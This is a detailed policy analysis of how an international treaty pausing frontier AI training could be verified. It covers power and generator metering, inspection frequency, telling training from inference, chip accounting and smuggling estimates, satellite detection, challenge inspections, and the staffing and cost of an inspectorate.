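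Low network traffic is weaker evidence that chips are off, because a single server can compute without sending anything and staff can carry data in and out on disks. The host also controls the switches that count the traffic. Heavy traffic does show that something is running, since thousands of chips on one training run exchange data constantly. During a full shutdown, the simplest option is to cut power to the switches too.

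A substation meter does not measure power generated on site. Most large data centres have diesel generators that can carry their full load during a power cut, and some have gas turbines that run all the time. Inspectors would need to meter or seal each generator's output, read its running-hours counter, and measure the fuel tanks. A diesel generator burns roughly 260 litres an hour to produce 1 megawatt. Powering 1,000 chips would therefore use about 6,000 litres a day, or a 30,000-litre tanker every five days, while 100,000 chips would need at least 20 tankers a day. Turbines deserve more attention than diesel engines because their gas arrives unseen through a pipe. Batteries matter less, because a bank that could carry 100 megawatts for five minutes could run 1,000 chips for only about eight hours before the host had to recharge it.

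AI chips are harder to switch off and check in buildings that also hold ordinary servers. Cutting power to the whole building would stop everything else running there, perhaps a bank's payments or a hospital's records. If the ordinary servers draw 20 megawatts and their load varies by a tenth over the day, the power drawn by 1,000 AI chips would fit within that variation, so a meter for the whole building could miss them. Scher and Thiergart propose unplugging only the AI servers and confirming this with cameras or visits. The AI racks would need their own breakers and meters, which may require rewiring some rooms. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers at declared sites, but they concede in the notes that separating them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building.

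### How long a lapse matters

Meters fail, seals break by accident and inspectors arrive late, so the parties need to decide how long a gap in monitoring they can tolerate. An H100's peak is slightly below 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so they would take about 147 days to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's.

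In one unwatched day, the chips could therefore do less than 1% of the computation for such a run, but more than three times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which the same chips could perform in about 42 minutes.

Random visits are good at catching long violations and bad at catching short ones. If inspectors arrive on any given day with a chance of 1 in 30, they come about once a month, and the chance that they miss a violation lasting d days is (29/30)^d. Some results for 100,000 H100s:

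| Length of violation | FLOP performed | Missed by weekly visits | Missed by monthly visits | Missed by quarterly visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 days | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 21% | 71% | 89% |
| 147 days | 5 × 10²⁶ | almost 0% | 0.7% | 19% |

On these figures, monthly visits would be enough to protect against a Grok 4-sized run, provided that inspectors who arrive during a violation notice it. They might not, because training programs save a copy of the model at regular intervals, which lets the host stop a run and resume it later. If guards delay the inspectors at the gate for two hours, technicians have time to shut everything down and let the racks cool. By doing this at every visit, the host could train for a total of 147 days without inspectors ever finding a chip running.

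Visits are reliable only if seals, cameras and meters record what happens between them, and the meters must store their readings where the host cannot edit them. Monitoring a breaker all day with instruments costs less than having people watch it, so the random visits serve mainly to check the instruments. A long gap in the readings has to count as a possible violation, because otherwise the host could avoid detection by making the meter fail.

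The strict ceiling also requires inspectors nearby. The draft suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach a site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. In 12 hours, 100,000 H100s perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a team sent when an alarm sounded could arrive after the forbidden run had finished. At sites of that size, the inspecting party would need staff living within an hour or two. As a domestic precedent, the draft's notes cite the two resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at each commercial nuclear plant.

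A short lapse in monitoring would not always be a disaster. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than many that anyone can already download, and the draft sets its ceiling low to allow for better algorithms. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by researchers who favour a pause, estimates that a secret run well beyond today's best models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A state that feared only such runs could tolerate losing a week of data from one site, provided that it found out and could demand an explanation. Repeated losses, or losses at many sites in the same week, would be harder to accept.

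### Why running chips cannot show what they are computing

All these checks become much less useful once chips are allowed to run, because training and inference look alike to an inspector standing beside the rack. The difference is in the calculations, since training also requires the chips to work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, share the results and update the weights.

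Instruments can distinguish training from other work, at least when the host is not trying to hide it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply to a single Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million samples a second. The chip ran 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. It identified training mainly from the part of the trace where the chip updates the weights.

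This is an impressive result for one chip on a bench, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 3% error rate would mean misjudging about 3,000 of them in each round of measurements. Repeating the measurements would average out random errors, but not errors that a host had deliberately caused. To examine that threat, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces from training programs altered in four ways to resemble inference.

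Measuring a whole site's power takes fewer sensors. A large training run keeps thousands of chips in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Scher and Thiergart report that these swings reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in the readings of a single outside meter and tracks changes in its pace. The power traces come from a mathematical model rather than a working data centre. The paper also estimates what it would cost a host to hide the rhythm and discusses other loads that produce a similar one.

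*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses the readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves, so it does not slow their work. A cloud company could use the method to check its customers. In a treaty inspection, the readings would come from the host's own machines, so the inspecting party would first need some assurance that the host had not altered the readings.

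Scher and Thiergart find that a state could fake most of the outward signs that distinguish training from inference. It could avoid a sudden jump in power use by adding servers to the job gradually. Chips tend to reach a different share of their peak performance in training than in inference, but a state could hide the difference by training less efficiently. That would lengthen the 147-day run by perhaps 20%, to about 176 days, which a determined government would surely accept. The size of a job also reveals little when one government controls the whole site and can split a large run into many small ones. Arithmetic precision is no more reliable, because developers have trained large models at the low precision once associated with inference.

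Training and inference are also becoming more alike. Developers now teach models to reason by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so the chips spend much of a training run generating text, as they do in inference. Ansari warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models gain more from extra computation while they answer. A classifier that works on programs from 2026 could fail on those from 2028 even if nobody tries to cheat.

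Baker and colleagues would use recomputation to check the host's declarations, and power sensors only to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. They expect hosts to be able to get around such systems until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

### Article VII of the draft treaty

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this problem, in the hope that most chips can keep running. Its first paragraph requires governments to accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared sites. The listed methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, and re-running declared work. A technical body set up under the treaty would choose among these methods and update its choice.

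Under the third paragraph, if the technical body finds that current methods cannot provide sufficient assurance, AI hardware "must be powered off, and its non-operation continually verified", by inspectors or by other approved means. A single visit would not be enough because, based on the lapse figures, seven hours without checks could be long enough for a forbidden run at a site with 100,000 H100s.

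The draft leaves the technical body to judge what counts as "sufficient assurance". The United States and China would probably argue over this site by site, each suspecting the other of wanting to close a rival's data centres. Scher and colleagues conclude in their notes that chips would probably need either to be monitored continuously on site or to stay off until remote monitoring technology matures. On-site monitoring is of limited use while inspectors cannot tell what a running chip is computing.

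David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that verification tools would let data centres turn back on after such a shutdown. How long that would take is uncertain. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special verification hardware.

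Secret sites could hardly let a rival examine their computations, but they could more easily let it confirm from the fence, with a meter on the supply cable and a thermal camera, that a building is cold and without power. Article VII allows sensitive facilities, such as those of armed forces or intelligence agencies, to rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Inspectors would still have to check for generators inside, and a site that had to stay in service could not use the power-off option.

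### If the host expels the inspectors

A seal shows that someone has opened a breaker but doesn't prevent them from opening it. A government that decided to leave the agreement could expel the inspectors, cut the padlocks and have most of 100,000 chips running the next day. The other side would know at once, and would have the restart time plus the length of the training run to respond before the model was finished.

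A Grok 4-sized run takes 147 days on 100,000 H100s. Sealed breakers delay the restart by a day, which adds little to the time available for a response. Storing the chips elsewhere delays it by a month or more, which lengthens that time by about a fifth. With a million chips, the same run takes only two weeks, so a month's delay triples the time available. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100,000 chips seven hours, so nearly all the time to respond comes from the restart delay. The delay therefore matters most where the host has a great many chips or the forbidden run is small.

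Removing the network cables would moderately delay a restart. In a typical large cluster, each chip has its own connection to a first layer of switches, and each further layer adds roughly as many cables again. A cluster of 100,000 chips with three layers would have about 300,000 cables. If each took five minutes to refit and test, 200 technicians working ten hours a day would finish in 12 or 13 days. If the inspecting party kept the cables and switches in another country, the host would have to find replacements. Unlike AI chips, this equipment is on general sale, so a government that planned to leave the agreement could stockpile it in advance unless the agreement required it to be counted too.

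The chips are still partly usable without the network. The eight H100s in one server have fast connections to one another and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten years. A newer rack of 72 connected chips would take just over a year if each chip only matched an H100, and less in practice because the chips are faster. Removing the cables between racks would therefore prevent large runs for as long as the cables were missing, but the breakers would also have to stay sealed.

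Removing the chips would delay a restart the longest. Two technicians might need half an hour to reinstall each server, so 200 people would take about six days to reinstall 12,500 servers. They would then need two weeks for cabling, plus time for transport and fixing faults. If the chips were stored in a third country, the host would have to bring them home first, and that country could refuse. Removing the site's main transformers instead would be cheaper. A 100-megawatt site has only a handful, and replacements often take years to arrive, although a host with its own gas turbines might manage without them.

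How long a restart should be made to take depends on what the other side would do with the time. Its simplest response is to switch its own chips back on, so a host that breaks the agreement gains little if both sides can restart equally fast. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power on its territory as China, so China might want American chips to be much slower to restart than its own. Scher and colleagues also point out that chips gathered in a few known places are easier to disable, and that this prospect should discourage a government from trying to restart them. They considered having existing chips destroyed, which would force a violator to make new ones, but decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss because they expect monitoring to work.

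Switches inside the chips could later replace padlocks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip. Each circuit would block part of the chip's work unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission, but manufacturers would have to build the circuits into new chips.

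## Finding chips that were never declared

Inspectors could count every chip and seal every breaker at every declared site and still miss a training run in a building that the host did not declare. Random sampling does not help, because inspectors draw the samples from the host's declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, and if it fails, the treaty covers only the computing power that its members choose to show. Baker and colleagues also treat this search as a separate goal, and they include both secret data centres and large collections of chips scattered over many places.

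### Counting what the factories made

The inspecting party can notice that chips are missing without knowing where they are, if it keeps good accounts. For one country the sum is:

hidden chips = made + imported − exported − broken or scrapped − declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps similar accounts for uranium and plutonium, and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". Even an honest country rarely gets a remainder of exactly zero, because every term contains errors. The inspecting party must therefore know how large a remainder honest errors could produce.

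For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out. Suppose that factories have made 20 million H100-equivalents, about the total in Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, and that a twentieth of them have since failed. The errors below are assumptions, chosen to show how the sum works:

| Term | H100-equivalents | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20 million | 1%, or 200,000 |
| Broken or scrapped | 1 million | 20%, or 200,000 |
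| Declared | 19 million | 0.1%, or 19,000 |

Independent errors partly offset one another, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(200,000² + 200,000² + 19,000²) ≈ 283,000

To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% when no chips are hidden, the inspecting party should raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds about 1.64 times this error, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. It would detect a hidden stock of that size only half the time. A stock would have to be twice as large, about 930,000, to be detected 95% of the time. With accounts of this quality, the inspecting party would usually miss a stock of 100,000.

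Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar figure by a different method. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, though they judged this figure rather than calculated it. It is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since nobody suggests that all the missing chips are in one place.

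Even if factory records showed exactly how many chips were made, the smallest undeclared stock that inspectors would reliably notice would still be about 660,000 chips, because nobody has kept a register of failed chips. A treaty could require hosts to keep every chip that fails in future until an inspector has seen it. For chips that operators threw away in 2024, the inspecting party would have to accept company records or an estimate.

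New chips are easier to account for. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips made before the treaty. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, predicted that factories would make 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that 40 million would exist by the end of that year. On those numbers, tracking that began in January 2026 would have covered more than half the stock within twelve months.

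The hidden chips would also wear out, but slowly. If 5% failed each year and the owner could not replace them, 77% would still work after five years.

### Smuggled chips in China

A balance for one country also depends on its imports and exports, and China's import records are badly incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled in.

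Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts from indictments and press investigations into chips that left the legal supply chain, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Finding that gap of 50,000 is a small-scale example of supply accounting, and the method's main weakness is that it cannot show where the missing chips went. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing Megaspeed chips may have reached China.

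Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling nobody has detected. It assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about 25%. This guess affects the first estimate more than any other input. If all 300,000 known chips had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million.

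The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. Its median is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first, and this agreement is mildly reassuring. Two other published estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and ChinaTalk, are also close, but they provide little independent support because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS.

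Tracing individual shipments accounts for very little of the total. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that uses trade and company records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which is roughly 540 chips at $25,000 each.

For a treaty, the width of Epoch AI's interval matters more than its midpoint. Suppose China declared all its legally acquired chips and 290,000 smuggled ones. The United States could not easily call the declaration a lie, because 290,000 is within the range that American researchers consider plausible. If smugglers had actually brought in 660,000, the declaration would leave out 370,000, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 40 days. If they had brought in 1.6 million, it would leave out 1.3 million, enough to complete the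 same run in 11 days.

The Chinese government may not know the true number either. According to Epoch AI, selling these chips is legal inside China, and many dealers handle small orders. A treaty would probably need an amnesty that let owners declare smuggled chips without losing them or exposing their suppliers to prosecution. This would narrow the interval more than further research abroad, though it would not reveal chips that the government had decided to hide.

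### Satellite images and electricity records

Records may show that chips are missing, but someone still has to find the building that houses them. Big data centres are easy to spot from above. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst examined two known sites, the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. In images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, she could identify the main halls, substations, cooling towers, gas turbines and rows of backup generators.

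Images taken over several months also expose false claims about construction. The company building Ajman announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steelwork was still not quite finished in August. The study estimated from the size of a new substation at Colossus that it could supply about 150 megawatts, and the local utility's announcements broadly confirmed this. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there in April 2025, when the company had permission for 15.

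The images gave a much poorer idea of what was inside. Epoch AI's method, which estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, compared with a published figure of 300. At 1.3 megawatts per 1,000 H100s, that range corresponds to about 150,000 to 385,000 chips. Ordinary satellite images cannot show racks, chips or indoor chillers, and they reveal little about whether a finished site is in use. According to the study, which focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, smaller ones may go unnoticed in existing buildings. Even large data centres may look too generic for analysts to find unless they already know roughly where to look.

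Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of the cooling equipment:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
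| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on such a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

Their main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a country for one, because a search also turns up thousands of other buildings that somebody has to rule out. The disagreement with the Federation of American Scientists is therefore smaller than it looks. Satellites can probably confirm a suspected 10-megawatt site, but nobody has publicly shown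 that they can find all such sites in a country the size of China. At the lowest commercial price in the study, $15 per square kilometre, one set of images of the whole country would cost more than $140 million, though governments also have their own satellites.

Satellite heat images may improve the odds of finding undeclared chips. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, which should be fine enough to show warm roofs and chillers. The Federation of American Scientists leaves this method for future research.

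Electricity records can also help locate undeclared data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts in 2023, which is few enough to check them all. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and lowering the threshold to 100 kilowatts would bring in millions of ordinary businesses. The records also come from electricity companies in the suspected country, whose government can withhold or alter them, and they omit sites that generate their own power.

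Public researchers have so far located only a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from satellite images, permits and company documents, covers sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch aimed to cover only the largest sites, and a government with more staff and better satellites would surely find many more.

### Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

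People who have seen a hidden site can reveal what a satellite cannot. In February 2026, Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* reported a US official's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow it to buy. The government was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. If the claim is right, American intelligence found chips that did not appear in export records. The public cannot check the claim, which Baker and colleagues count as a drawback of national intelligence. Other countries have little reason to believe a rival's agency, and the agency can seldom show its evidence without exposing a source.

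Governments can find more undeclared chips by directing their spy agencies to look for them. CNAS (2025) proposed making chip smuggling a top priority for American intelligence collection, with a joint team to pass leads to the export-control office. It also asked Congress to authorise a whistleblower programme.

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification report lists it among the mechanisms that could serve a wide range of policy goals. How well it works depends largely on how many people know the secret. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting the site within a year, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the chance that the secret lasts a year is 82% for 20 people, 13% for 200 and almost zero for 1,000. A site with 100,000 chips needs hundreds of builders, electricians and technicians, as well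 as AI researchers to use it, while a few trusted engineers could run one with 500 chips.

Assuming that people decide independently overstates the inspecting party's chances, because a government that hides a data centre will choose loyal staff, watch them and punish their families if they talk. Baker and colleagues therefore rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, and say the same of formal interviews, in which inspectors question staff and look for contradictions. Both would work better if the treaty guaranteed informants a safe way to report and somewhere else to live. Inspectors can also ask to interview particular people, such as well-known AI researchers who have stopped publishing.

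To follow up a tip, inspectors need challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places the host has not declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such visits. The inspectors' task is simpler than at a declared site, because they need only establish whether the building holds more AI chips than the treaty allows. They could detect any large number by looking at the building's power supply and cooling.

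Inspectors would have difficulty getting into a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but the host can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive. That is long enough to empty a small site, but hardly long enough to remove the transformers and cooling plant from a big one. No member is known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments fear that a rival would use such visits to spy on military bases, and that a false accusation would embarrass the accuser. In 1999 American inspectors visited Kumchang-ri, a North Korean tunnel complex that intelligence agencies suspected of housing a secret nuclear facility, and found it empty.

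An AI treaty could set an annual quota of challenge inspections, so that they would be seen as routine rather than as accusations. It could also let the host cover equipment and documents that have nothing to do with AI chips. Refusing an inspection would have to count as a violation, because otherwise any host with something to hide would refuse.

### The 98.5% estimate

The most confident published estimate of how many chips a search would find comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the two countries to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The argument is that most chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use whole power plants' worth of electricity,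 and that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander's summary does not give the calculation, which he attributes to a supplement on covert projects.

The remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 chips out of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 750,000 out of the roughly 50 million that may exist at the end of 2026. At 40% of peak throughput, 300,000 would complete a Grok 4-sized training run in 49 days, and 750,000 would complete it in 20 days.

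Alexander also applies the 1.5% figure to China alone, where it is much harder to believe. If China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 1.5% would be about 28,000. The United States would have to know China's total almost exactly to be confident that no more than 28,000 were missing, but Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide. Customer records are least useful for chips whose buyers lied to obtain them. China could reduce the uncertainty by cooperating, but an estimate that relies on China's honesty is of little use for detecting chips it has chosen to hide.

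The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, because with so little computing power it could run far fewer experiments than today's laboratories. It could still repeat today's largest training run in a few weeks, but it could not easily keep advancing at the pace of an industry with dozens of times as many chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group describes its modelling as a best guess and adds that its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

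### The dispute over 16 chips

MIRI's draft treaty is far stricter about what may stay outside monitoring. It allows each unmonitored site only 16 H100-equivalents, which looks extremely low compared with the largest training runs. At half of peak performance, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. One reader of the draft argued that the treaty could safely allow 64 chips, since runs of that size have not yet caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years to match today's frontier.

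The drafters reply that the comparison should use a training run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, not Grok 4's. That ceiling is a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total, and 16 H100s would reach it in about four years at the same efficiency. Developers could cut this to two years by training at a lower numerical precision, at which an H100 performs twice as many operations a second.

The main dispute is over how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, the 2,000 years would shrink to 74 after three years, eight after five and less than one after seven. If it fell only tenfold over the whole life of the treaty, the 2,000 years would shrink to 200. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to keep progress closer to the slower case, but ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. A limit meant to last for decades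 therefore has to be much lower than one for the next two years.

The low limit also guards against many small sites working together. Each site could be legal on its own, so a search for oversized buildings would miss them. Collecting a million H100-equivalents would take 200 sites if each could hold 5,000, but 62,500 if each could hold 16. But 1,000 sites of 16 could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP together in under two days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster.

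In practice they would be much slower, because the connections between cities carry far less data than the cables inside a data centre. According to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run spread over many places has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. He also cites *Plan A*'s estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could enlist in secret.

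This is good evidence against secret training at the scale of Grok 4 on scattered hardware, but weaker evidence that secret runs would stay below MIRI's ceiling. A run a thousandth the size of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 5 × 10²³, half the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Developers are also working on training methods that need less communication, and they have a legitimate reason to continue, because these methods would let companies combine data centres that together need more power than any single grid could supply.

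### The smallest run that inspectors could prevent

In their post *Is a pause enforceable*, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, without deliberate concealment, investigators could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, but far fewer below that size. They conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

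The paper's conclusion is weaker for hosts that conceal their sites, which a treaty also has to deal with. It cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and even the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of concealment is very uncertain.

What a hidden site of either size could do depends on the ceiling in the treaty. The four complete agreements in their comparison set very different ones:

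| Proposal | Ceiling on one training run | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s | Time for 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

Investigators could plausibly detect violations of a 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling on training runs, because a site small enough to escape them would need years to exceed it. But that ceiling is twice the size of the largest known run, so it would stop further growth without returning the world to weaker models. A site that satellites could easily miss would exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within days, so enforcing that limit would depend much more on supply accounts, informants and the threat of punishment than on finding buildings.

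The limit of detection also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Today 10,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's training. If the computation required fell by a factor of three each year, then by the end of the treaty's second year the same hidden chips could train an equally capable model in a little over five months.

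## How many inspectors, at what cost and how soon

Posts that must be staffed around the clock need more inspectors than counting chips, checking seals or following up tips. A year has 8,760 hours. An inspector who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, and spends the other eight on leave, illness and training, covers 1,760 of them, so each round-the-clock post needs five people.

### A first estimate

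Suppose a halt covers 300 large sites, each with four such posts: one at the staff entrance, one at the loading door, one for watching the cameras and meters, and one for patrolling the halls.

300 sites × 4 posts × 5 people = 6,000 people

At $250,000 a year each, for pay, housing, travel and equipment, they would cost $1.5 billion a year. The 300 is only an illustration, because nobody has a complete list of sites. Other inputs give very different totals:

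| Sites | Permanent posts at each | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 2,000 | $0.5 billion |
| 300 | 2 | 3,000 | $0.75 billion |
| 300 | 4 | 6,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 1,000 | 4 | 20,000 | $5 billion |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100,000 | $25 billion |

The last row assumes 50 million H100-equivalents spread across buildings that hold 5,000 each, which is far more scattered than the real stock. The first row shows how much the parties could save by moving chips into a few guarded places.

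The figure of $250,000 per person is a guess, but it can be checked against spending at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, 39% of the operating budget. About 870 people work in the safeguards department, which runs the inspections, according to *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the IAEA's bulletin. That is €197,000 per person, or roughly $227,000 at $1.15 to the euro. The staff figure is older than the budget, and governments pay for some of the department's work separately, so the true cost per person is probably a little higher.

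A larger correction is needed for support staff, because only about 275 of the 870 people regularly go into the field. The others analyse samples, study states' declarations, maintain instruments and run computer systems. Dividing the budget by the field inspectors alone gives €623,000 (about $717,000) each, and at that rate 6,000 inspectors would cost $4.3 billion a year. Verifying a halt would not require laboratories for nuclear samples, and a guard at a loading door needs less support than a nuclear inspector. The annual cost for 300 sites with four posts each is therefore probably between $1.5 billion and $4.3 billion.

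Either sum is small compared with the industry's spending. The New Carlisle site alone cost $35 billion. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, and the new capacity costs only $10,000 per H100-equivalent, companies will spend $300 billion on chips that year. The inspectorate would cost between 0.5% and 1.4% of that. At $1.5 billion a year, it would cost $30 a year for each of the 50 million H100-equivalents.

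Governments might still fail to pay. The IAEA's member states agreed to freeze its budget for 2026 and 2027 without allowing for inflation, which cut €51 million from the agency's original proposal over the two years. Meanwhile, the number of nuclear sites keeps growing. In May 2026 the EU complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of members' regular contributions for 2025, was still unpaid. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) says that the regular budget covers inspections, but that new capabilities depend increasingly on voluntary support. A halt inspectorate funded the same way would be easy to weaken, because a government that disliked its findings could pay late. A fee on chip owners would be more dependable, though owners whose chips earn nothing would resist it.

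### Permanent posts or regular visits

The IAEA covers more than 1,300 sites with fewer than 300 inspectors because the inspectors are rarely on site, and it relies on seals, cameras and unattended instruments between visits. In 2021 about 280 inspectors spent 14,600 days in the field, which is 52 days per inspector and 11 inspector-days per site. Staffing four posts around the clock at one data centre would take 4,380 eight-hour shifts a year, almost 400 times the IAEA's figure per site. The IAEA's numbers have barely changed since 2021. In 2024 it carried out just over 3,000 verifications in the field, between two and three for each site.

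A halt could work in the same way if it aimed only at very large training runs. Suppose a team of four spends three days a month at each of 300 sites, which takes 43,200 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spent 52 days a year in the field, as at the IAEA, this would require about 830 inspectors and cost about $600 million a year at the IAEA's full cost per inspector. Monthly visits would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, but not for one of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s finish in seven hours. The treaty's compute ceiling therefore changes the number of inspectors by a factor of about seven, which affects the cost more than any plausible error in the salary estimate.

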